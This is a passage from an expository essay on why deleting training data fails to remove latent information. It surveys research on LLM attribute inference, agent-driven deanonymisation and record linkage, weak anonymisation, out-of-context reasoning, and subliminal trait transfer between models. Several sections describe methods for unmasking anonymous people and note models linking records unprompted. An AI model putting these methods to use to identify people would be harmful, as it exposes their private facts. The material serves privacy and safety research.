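Deleting a document can also strengthen the inference it was meant to prevent. Suppose a fourth document mentions a clear blood test, and clear tests are three times as common among people without the illness. With all four documents, the probability that the person has the illness is 29%. If an engineer deletes the blood test because it is obviously medical, the probability rises to 55%. This cannot happen in strict deduction, where restoring a fact can only add conclusions. The pruning step in Wu and colleagues' search relied on that rule,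 which does not hold here.

A reasoner can infer a probable fact about someone by combining several items about that person, linking the dataset to outside information, or applying a pattern learned from other people. Each method calls for a different kind of deletion, and for some, no deletion within the dataset is enough to prevent the inference.

### Clues in a person's own words

In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone on an online forum complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. Drivers use this manoeuvre particularly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city from that one remark, although a search of the text for "Melbourne" would find nothing. In a longer version, the writer also complains about the price of something in size 34D and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Together the remarks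 suggest a woman in Melbourne between 45 and 50.

Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer personal facts from 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They labelled the profiles by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth, and kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched 85.5% of those labels with its first guess and 95.2% with one of its first three. The labellers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as a human and took less than a hundredth of the time.

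Accuracy varied by attribute and by model. GPT-4 got 86% of locations right but only 63% of incomes. On the same comments, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and a version ten times larger scored 66%. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, recovered more personal attributes from existing records than the models in the main experiment had. The newer models could also reason at length, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that. So the same documents contain more latent information as reasoners improve, and a deletion that was sufficient in 2023 may not be sufficient now.

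People are poor judges of what their own writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance. Someone who doesn't realize that a remark reveals their home city won't know to list it for deletion.

An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as web search, can also collect the items itself. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a search finds directly, facts that a single source implies, and facts that emerge only from combining several sources. Its agent started with only the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts found about 15 per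 person in 18 minutes, all correct.

The count of 96 includes facts that some web page states outright, so it doesn't measure inference alone. Chen and colleagues also chose researchers because their public records are unusually large and orderly, so most people would be harder to profile.

### Linking to outside records

Database researchers have long worried about the *inference problem*, in which a user combines permitted answers to learn a forbidden one. Suppose a company's database hides individual salaries but gives totals. A user who asks for the total for Carlos's team of five, and then for the total without him, can subtract to find his salary. The database could block the second query, but it can't stop the user from getting that total elsewhere.

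*Auxiliary information* is information from outside a dataset that someone combines with it. The best-known demonstration of its power is Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). Many American states collected hospital records and distributed them without names or addresses, but often with each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the list of registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three details together with names. Anyone with both datasets could search the voter list for the details in a hospital record and, if only one voter matched, attach that voter's name to the diagnosis. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney used this method to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

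Sex, postcode and birth date can identify someone because there are far more combinations than people. Two sexes, five postcodes and every birthday over a hundred years give 365,000 combinations, and Cambridge had 54,805 voters. Sweeney calls such a set of details a *quasi-identifier*, because none of them identifies a person alone but the combination often does. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%.

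Even a person whose details are unique can't be identified from an outside list that doesn't include them. In a later project described in Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Sweeney's team looked at volunteers who had published their DNA, of whom about 579 had given all three details. The team could name 241 of them, or 42%, and nearly all of those names were right.

The hospital record and the voter's entry form a supporting set (as defined in the previous section) for a named person's diagnosis, but they have different owners. A hospital that wants to break the link can delete or blur only its own record. It also has to guess what other lists exist, including lists that nobody has published yet.

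Linking used to require tables with matching columns or a patient investigator, but models can now do it with ordinary text. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first paper at a security conference, with the name hidden. In another post, they praise the food near campus, and the platform displays the city they posted from. That city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent can combine these clues to name the person.

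*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with an older method. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that they could match anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to named people using a few ratings known from elsewhere. Ko and colleagues drew 1,000 Netflix users at random, took a few of one user's ratings, distorted the scores and dates, and tested whether each method could identify which of the 1,000 records they came from. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, though its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%.

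The same researchers found that models sometimes link records without being asked. They made pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in common, and gave models an ordinary task that needed both tables, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%.

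The largest tests are in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. They then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. One model summarised what each account revealed about its owner. The system converted the summaries into lists of numbers to quickly find the 100 accounts most similar to a given LinkedIn profile. A second model selected the most likely match or selected none, and a third model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score.

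Lermen and colleagues controlled the system's error rate by accepting only high-confidence matches. When 99% of its matches had to be correct, the system found 45% of the people, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The search for similar accounts found only 4% without the later reasoning steps, so most of the gain came from using a model to evaluate clues.

Small disclosures add up here much as in the example of Carlos's illness. In another of their tests, the system had to match people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones, and up to one in ten of its matches could be wrong. It matched 3% of the people who mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

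Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying very hard to hide, so the system would probably identify a smaller share of people who are. They argue that the error rate should differ less between the two groups, because a cautious system can decline to guess about a difficult account.

A single text is sometimes enough to identify its author. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 could give the username behind 31% of Reddit comments from the text alone, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. All the comments were posted after Opus 5.5 came out, so that model can't have memorised them. Accuracy rose with exposure in the training data, which suggests that the models recognise people whose other writing they were trained on. If so, the auxiliary information is already in the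 model's parameters, and deleting the comment would not remove it.

### What anonymising the text achieves

The usual precaution before releasing text is to remove names, places, dates and other identifying details. Like unlearning with a forget set, this method works from a list of stated items, and it fails in a similar way.

Staab and colleagues ran their dataset of Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removed every location, organisation, age, date and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The tool mostly removed observable information and left most of the latent information in place. The researchers had rated how hard each attribute was for a person to infer, and accuracy across the attributes they tested fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest, which the text more or less states, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest.

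A more recent test pits several defences against agents that can search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work from public facts about real people, so that they would know the right answers. They removed direct identifiers and asked models to name the person. The best five of 15 set-ups succeeded about 48% of the time. Wen and Li then tried their defences on 143 of the interviews, all of which at least one model had already solved, so the starting accuracy was higher:

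| Defence | Average accuracy of the attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and other standard categories | 62% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacking model to respect privacy | 22% |

After masking, at least one model could still name the person in 85% of the interviews. Ordinary phrasing identified people, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a length of time, and it contains little for a tool to mask. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps those facts. Adding false details worked better, but it makes the text untrue, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

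The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the instruction only works if whoever is running the model chooses to give it, which an attacker won't. Some models also ignored it, and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with it than without. When a model withheld the name, it had still found the name during its search 37% of the time, and 58% of the time it described the person's distinguishing details. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction could also get in the way of legitimate work. When asked to find a named person in an anonymous table, Claude 4.5 almost stopped making the link, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5 reduced its links by almost as much, and its completion rate fell by only five points.

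Wen and Li's experiment also gives a rough idea of how much unlearning could help. With web search turned off, three open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Perfect unlearning could in principle prevent those identifications, but not the ones where the name first appeared in a search result. For the strongest of the three models, the two kinds were about equally common.

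These figures don't show how often anonymous people get identified in practice, because Wen and Li drew on people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. They could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%) of the 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released in anonymised form. They probably couldn't verify some correct matches, since nobody outside Anthropic has the list of names.

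A developer deciding whether a text is safe to release therefore needs to measure the remaining risk. *RAT-Bench* (2026) proposes a way to do this, in which a model guesses a person's details from the anonymised text. If it gets a direct identifier right, such as a phone number, the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the probability that the indirect details it guessed correctly single the person out. Because the result is a number between 0 and 1, somebody again has to choose a threshold for treating the text as anonymous.

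### Patterns learned from other people

So far, every inference has used something that the person wrote or that somebody recorded about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a developer deletes all the data about one individual, $p_0$, and retrains the model from scratch. The training data still include other people, $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, who resemble $p_0$. A user then gives the model some details about $p_0$, perhaps public ones such as an address and age, and asks about $p_0$'s health. The model answers using what it learned from the others, and its answer may well be right.

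Deleting Carlos's records doesn't stop a model from inferring his illness. Three of his habits served as clues, but the base rate of 2% and the likelihood ratios of 5, 4 and 3 came from other people's records. Suppose the training data cover 1,000 people with all three habits, including Carlos, and 550 of them have the illness. If Carlos is one of the 550, deleting his records leaves 549 in 999, which still rounds to 55.0%. Anyone who knows his habits can type them into the prompt and get the same answer.

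To weaken the pattern, the developer would have to delete the records of many people who never asked for their data to be removed and may be happy for the model to use it. The model would also lose knowledge that a doctor might need. The remaining options are to stop the user from supplying the clues, which is hopeless if the clues are public, or to suppress the answer.

Many people would say that there is nothing here to remove, because a model that infers Carlos's illness from his habits has revealed a fact about people with those habits. The fact would be the same if Carlos had never been born, so on this view he has little claim to have it deleted. The inference resembles imputation, in which statisticians fill in a missing value in a table by looking at similar rows. Jayaraman and Evans raise this comparison in the title of a 2022 paper, *Are attribute inference attacks just imputation?*,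 which is listed in *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's records can affect a result, is designed to allow inferences of this kind.

The objection partly applies to the experiments on guessing attributes. GPT-4 got the sex of Reddit users right 98% of the time, but if most of the profiles belonged to men, always answering "male" would also have scored well. A fair test would report how much more accurate the model is than a guess based only on population figures. The objection is weaker for location, because no single city is likely to be the right answer for anything close to 86% of Reddit users. Imputation from population statistics also can't find the username behind a comment, because that requires telling the author apart from people who resemble them.

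The objection is right about the pattern, but its conclusion is wrong in Carlos's case. A model that gives him a 2% chance of having the illness is only repeating a statistic, but to reach 55% it has to use his mornings off, his drinking and his pharmacy, which are facts about him. Bogen and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model that could infer someone's health and a company that has done so and stored the answer. The stored answer is new data about a particular person, which the company can find and delete. California's privacy regulators already treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. Bogen and colleagues think suppression may be more suitable when a model is merely able to make the inference.

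How much this matters to someone may also depend on why they complained. Bogen and colleagues note that if a person objected to a company using their records without consent, deleting the records may settle the complaint, even if a model can still make inferences about that person from data that other people agreed to share. Deletion would not satisfy someone who wanted to keep an illness secret. It also would not help the 450 healthy people in the example who have all three habits, if a model labels them as ill.

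## How language models learn facts that no training document states

In most of the experiments so far, the reasoner was given the clues. GPT-4, for example, read the Reddit comments before guessing where their writer lived. But a model may have already drawn a conclusion from documents it saw in training, and can then use it when none of those documents is in the prompt. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, where the context is the text a model can read when it answers. It matters for removal because a user can then get the latent fact without supplying any clues.

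In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could put together hints from different training documents. They were worried that a developer might delete every statement of a hazardous fact about pathogens but leave hints in other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

### A city known by its distances

Their experiments start from a hidden value, $z$. One procedure, $\varphi_T$, uses $z$ to generate training documents, and another, $\varphi_E$, uses it to generate test questions:

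$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

Each document $d_i$ contains a little evidence about $z$, but none states it. The questions $Q$ look different from the documents, and a model can do well on them only if it has inferred $z$. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

In the best-known task, $z$ is the fact that "City 50337" is Paris. A typical document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, and others give a compass direction. Treutlein and colleagues used 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They worded each distance and each direction in five ways, for a total of 5,000 documents, and added 45 comparing the hidden city with itself and four other hidden cities. They added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances so that a model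 couldn't just match them to figures it had memorised.

A person with a globe could locate the city from three distances. Its distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney, a second distance usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which point is right. If we treat the distances as exact and ignore the directions, almost any three of the 500 cities give a supporting set, so there are more than 20 million such sets. To break every set, an engineer would have to delete the distances to 498 of the cities.

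Treutlein and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on documents like these, each with Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos as the hidden cities. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. The researchers also asked the models which of five foods is common in the hidden city, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries. The models gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the hidden-city questions.

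A model might say "Paris" only because Paris is famous, so as a baseline the researchers measured how often it gave the same answer about the other codes. When they put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, again without written reasoning, the model did no better than this baseline. They concluded that the models probably work out the city during training, rather than working it out from recalled distances when asked.

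A city's fame still affects the results. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues chose five very well-known cities for this reason, so the model would probably have scored below 56% on an obscure town.

### Coins, functions and hidden digits

The other four tasks hide different kinds of value:

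| Task | What a training document gives | Hidden value | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's bias | Could often tell which side a coin favoured, but not whether it was biased at all |
| Functions | A number and the output of a named function | The function | Defined most of the simple functions correctly |
| Mixture of functions | Three numbers and their outputs, from one of two unnamed functions | The pair of functions | Did poorly, but better than guessing |
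| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden digits, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | The digits | Gave the correct digit a probability of 80% on average |

In the coin task, each document contains almost no evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.8. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 8/7, and a tail multiplies them by 2/3. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that even an ideal reasoner needs at least 122 flips to identify the right probability 90% of the time.

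When the researchers asked the models which of the two biases the coin had, all of them preferred 0.8. But the models trained on a 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The parameters therefore held information about the bias, although any one of these models would have answered "0.8" whether or not it was true. A removal test based only on a model's preferred answer could miss a latent fact in the same way.

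Results varied widely between functions. GPT-3.5 defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined $x + 5$ correctly, often giving a similar function such as $x + 3$ instead. Yet in a separate run it could define $x + 883$, which is unlikely to have appeared often in its earlier training data. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including chance and the random names they gave the functions, but don't know which is right.

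The mixture task tested whether the names helped models learn the hidden facts. A name like "City 50337" gives a model a label to which it can attach what it learns, and is also a clue that there is something to find out. Without a label, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at identifying the two functions that produced them. Real documents may be closer to this case, since they rarely refer to a hidden fact by one consistent code.

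Treutlein and colleagues are cautious about what their experiments imply for dangerous knowledge. Every document in their datasets was relevant, while ordinary training data would bury the clues among unrelated text, though they add that its greater variety might help. Results varied between training runs and between wordings of a question. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer unstated facts in cases that matter for safety, which would need much more complex reasoning. They trained most of their models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the training works, but they got similar results on the parity task with Meta's openly available Llama 3.

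### Facts that a model stores but doesn't combine

Models often fail at much easier inferences. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts. Some training documents put the description before the name, stating for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. On questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time. Other documents put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". On questions such as who directed that film, accuracy was zero, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

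GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, which would lower the second figure, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

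A system of formal rules like the one Wu and colleagues used for families would make this inference in one step, and so would GPT-4 if the original sentence were in its prompt. The difficulty comes from training, in which a model like GPT-4 learns to predict each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" therefore teaches the model what follows her name, but little about which name goes with the film.

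Other training methods reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal test where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. So even with the same data, whether a reversed fact is latent in the elicitation sense depends on how the developer trained the model.

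Treutlein and colleagues' models could find a hidden function's input from its output, although they were trained only on the forward direction. The researchers think this worked because the models could already invert simple functions. Chaining two hidden functions was much harder, and the models beat the baseline by only 6% on that task.

Joining two separately learned facts is also hard, as the experiment with Russ and Hay showed. Balesni and colleagues then tested pairs in which one fact was real. They trained Llama 3 8B on sentences such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created that language, or when it came out. Across 17 such datasets, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the combined question immediately about 20% of the time, but almost never did so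 when both facts were invented.

If Carlos is at a party at Susan's house, a model may not connect the two facts needed to infer which city he is in, because both are obscure. If the party is at the White House, the model has already learned which city that is in, so one new document could be enough.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to find out why the inference fails. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so to get from Russ to the city it has to retrieve Hay in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. Deliberately storing the two facts in that order didn't help, and chance alone should produce that order about half the time, so the wrong order doesn't seem to explain the failure.

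The researchers suspect a mismatch of formats. From one document the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, and from another it learns to read "Hay" as the start of a question. The internal form that suits the first task may not suit the second. Writing the name down solves this because the model can then read it like any other word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives this idea some support. It reports that a "looped" design, which makes the layers represent information in matching ways, lets models combine two facts reliably. If that holds for large models, changing the design could make many more facts available without written reasoning.

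Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* tested this with prompts that gave the birth years of three people, followed by three statements that each matched one person's birth year to another's, for example Bob's to Ann's. The model then had to complete a sentence about when Bob was born. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, succeeded at a comparable task in tests by Balesni and colleagues, probably because Meta had trained it on far more text and then tuned it to answer questions.

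The number of steps also matters. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues taught models statements such as $a < b$ and $b < c$, then asked about $a < c$ without putting either statement in the prompt. The models' performance changed with the complexity of the task.

### Why a model can find Paris but not Hay's birthplace

Getting from City 50337 to a French dish seems to take at least as many steps as getting from Russ to Hay's birthplace. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest why the first may be easier. A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Researchers can push a model towards a concept, such as caution, by adding a fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, at one of the layers.

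Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on several out-of-context tasks using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network. The add-on's contributions at different words nearly always lay along a single direction, so it was in effect a steering vector. When they replaced the add-on with a vector extracted from it, the model still showed some of the same behaviour. They also trained steering vectors directly, and in most tasks these worked at least as well as the add-on.

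Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already has a concept of what it needs to find, and that training steers it towards that concept. The documents about City 50337 would then attach a new label to Paris, which the model already associates with France and its food. Training on Russ and Hay would have to create both concepts from nothing. This would also explain why Balesni and colleagues had more success when one fact was real, although Wang and colleagues didn't test that case.

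The explanation is incomplete. Gemma 3 almost completely failed the city and function tasks when add-ons were trained for all its layers at once, and it did better with an add-on in a single layer. The vectors trained for a code name also differed from one run to the next, and were not much like the difference between the model's representations of "London" and of the code. An engineer trying to erase the conclusion from the parameters would probably not know in advance which vector to look for.

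Association can also lead to false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues from experiments on five models that the same mechanism produces correct inferences when two things are causally related and hallucinations when they are not. For instance, if several of Susan's guests happen to be vegetarians, a model might treat Carlos as one too. A developer who tests for latent facts may therefore find conclusions that don't follow from the data.

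### Models that describe their own training

The hidden value can be a fact about the model itself. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) in which models learned to choose the riskier of two options in many scenarios, with no label showing which option was riskier. The models later described themselves as risk-takers. The paper also reports that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure" (quoted in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

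Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that the smallest possible LoRA add-on is enough to give a model the ability to describe its learned habits, and that a single steering vector reproduces nearly all of the effect. They also found that the ability is specific to each kind of task, so a model that can describe one learned habit may not be able to describe another.

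Narrow training can also change unrelated behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that was trained to give 19th-century names for birds and began to act as though it were living in the 19th century, although none of the training examples included an instruction to do so. A forget set for that behaviour would have to include the bird names, which look harmless individually.

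A harder task is to recognise something from its behaviour after training only on a description of it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained models on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation in one of these styles, as if it had written the replies, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin. It mostly failed with the other two, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give that name. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

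### Where the evidence stands

Larger models seem to be better at inferring facts that no training document states. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of those tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data, so its advantage probably came from inferring the latent facts. Recent models also do far better than GPT-4 on Greenblatt's two-step questions.

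Most of the mechanistic studies, however, used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used documents written for them. The results show that a model can identify something familiar from thousands of small clues. They give much less reason to think that a model will connect two obscure facts without writing out its reasoning when each fact appeared only once, in separate documents. Inferring a private person's whereabouts is more like connecting two obscure facts. Inferring knowledge about pathogens may be more like identifying something familiar, since a model trained on a lot of biology already has most of the concepts the clues would point to.

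None of this protects Carlos much if the model can write out its steps. In the test with Russ and Hay, writing out the steps was enough for all four models to succeed.

### Traits that no reader could find in the data

A patient reader with all the documents about City 50337 could work out that it is Paris. *Subliminal learning*, the effect in Cloud and colleagues' experiment with cats and numbers, is an extreme case because the data contain nothing for a reader to work out. Researchers call the model that wrote the numbers the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student".

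The numbers had also been filtered. The usual procedure discards any reply that has the wrong format or contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of replies. The remaining replies still transmitted the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also explains this with steering vectors. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal vectors in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that starts as a copy of the same model learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own vectors in much the same direction. In that model, shifting in that direction also produces a preference for cats, so the student learns the preference along with the number patterns.

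They tested this by cancelling the shift in the teacher while leaving the instruction in place. Students trained on the resulting numbers did not acquire the trait. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

This also explains why the trait passes mainly between models that share a starting point. The link between certain number patterns and cats is an accident of one model's parameters, and other models will have different links. When Blank and colleagues applied the shift for a trait in OLMo, a model from a different family, it made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions work in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language, which may carry a meaning that both models share.

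So only a near copy of the model that wrote the numbers can reliably extract the trait from them. The dataset contains the trait on the elicitation reading of "latent", though only for certain models, but not on the deduction reading.

The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports a test in which a Qwen student model learned from numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. During training, an opening instruction called the student ChatGPT. With the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers to questions about its preferences, up from 9% before training. With no opening instruction the figure was 13%, and with Qwen's usual instruction it was below 1%. Training the whole network instead of a LoRA add-on eliminated the effect, and Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with LoRA-style training.

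That makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but developers can't dismiss it, because LoRA is a common way to adapt models. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect reliably through OpenAI's training service, whose training methods OpenAI hasn't published.

### What this does to filtering by content

People often try to keep unwanted content out of a model by filtering out the training documents that contain it. A filter that reads one document at a time would pass every document that gives a distance to City 50337, because each is harmless by itself. A better filter could compare the documents and work out which city they describe, but comparing documents wouldn't help with subliminal learning.

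Stricter content checks have not stopped preferences from passing from teacher to student models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences, and the researchers kept only the faithful paraphrases. Students trained on sentences unrelated to the animal became 19.1 percentage points more likely to favour dolphins. When the sentences contradicted the preference, the increase was 18.1 points. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the researchers filtered data for eight new tasks with a list of rules and GPT-4.1, and an animal preference still passed to the student in all eight.

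A developer who checks the student only for the teacher's trait may also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that students often acquired a related preference, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data come from and testing the model that generated them, because searching the text for the trait doesn't work. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a way to detect and block the transfer. In its tests, the method worked without harming the student's performance. Both approaches consider a document's origin or its effect on training as well as its content.

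The worry for unlearning is that a developer might delete a forget set, go back to an earlier copy of the model, and then train that copy on text written by the version that had seen the deleted documents. That text could pass every search for the forgotten content and still restore some of the documents' influence. But in the experiments, models have passed on preferences and, in Cloud and colleagues' work, harmful behaviour. The experiments don't show that a model could pass on a specific fact, such as where Carlos will be on Thursday, through a list of numbers.

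## Leaving the data out before training

The most thorough way to stop a document from affecting a model is never to train on it. A developer can leave the document out before first training the model, a practice known as *data filtering*. If somebody asks for a deletion later, the developer can discard the model and retrain from scratch without it. Any information that remains after retraining will also remain after a method that only approximates retraining with less computation.

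### What retraining guarantees

Suppose two companies hold the same set of documents, $T$. The first also holds some extra documents $S$, and the second holds different extra documents $S'$. Both delete the extras and train new models on what is left. For any set of models $E$, such as all the models that can give Susan's phone number,

$$\Pr[A((T \cup S) \setminus S) \in E] \;=\; \Pr[A((T \cup S') \setminus S') \in E]$$

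because both companies are now training on $T$. Nobody who examines one of the new models can learn anything about which documents its company deleted. In this sense the deleted documents had no influence on the model at all.

The guarantee holds only if the company retrains the model from scratch. As Bogen and colleagues point out, that means throwing away all the earlier training, including what the old model learned from documents that nobody objected to. Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but a developer has to plan for them before training the original model, so they can't be added afterwards to a model like Meta's Llama 3 405B.

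The guarantee covers the deleted documents, not the information in them. If $T$ still implies the target fact, a model trained on $T$ may still produce it. The equation above still holds in that case, because both companies' models would be equally likely to produce the fact.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Engineers often miss some of the data they want to leave out, because web-scale training data isn't sorted by the people it concerns and the tools for searching it make mistakes. Even with a perfect tool, someone would have to specify what to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a company asked to remove someone's photographs should also delete family photographs, or ones where the person is only in the background. Text raises similar questions. A message may reveal that Carlos is in Philadelphia while calling him only "my brother", and a paraphrase can repeat a deleted sentence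 without sharing a phrase with it. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures can still draw Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are photographs people took at Disney World.

Models can also learn from very small amounts of data that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from English training documents, a few of which quoted a French sentence or two. A filter that sorted whole documents by language would have kept them all.

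Even if a developer finds and removes all the data about something, the model can still output it. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who removes all the training data associated with a particular phone number. The new model still learns the format from many other phone numbers, so it may generate the deleted one. This might not matter much, because although a model that makes up plausible digits will sometimes produce a real number, nothing then connects the number to its owner.

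A deleted number can still be inferred if the remaining numbers follow a pattern. Suppose Susan's office assigns desk numbers in alphabetical order, and the data still include the numbers of the colleagues just before and after her, which end in 41 and 43. Anyone who knows the system can work out that Susan's number ends in 42, even if every document that stated it has been deleted.

In other cases the developer can find the premises but doesn't want to delete them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a school chemistry course, which contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Each lesson is harmless and useful, so every minimal removal set includes something the developer wants to keep. Someone who knows a formula can't necessarily make the substance, though for a sufficiently dangerous molecule the formula alone might be a risk. Bogen and colleagues contrast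 the course with data that are dangerous in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. A developer may be able to delete such data without losing much else.

### Filtering out a dangerous subject

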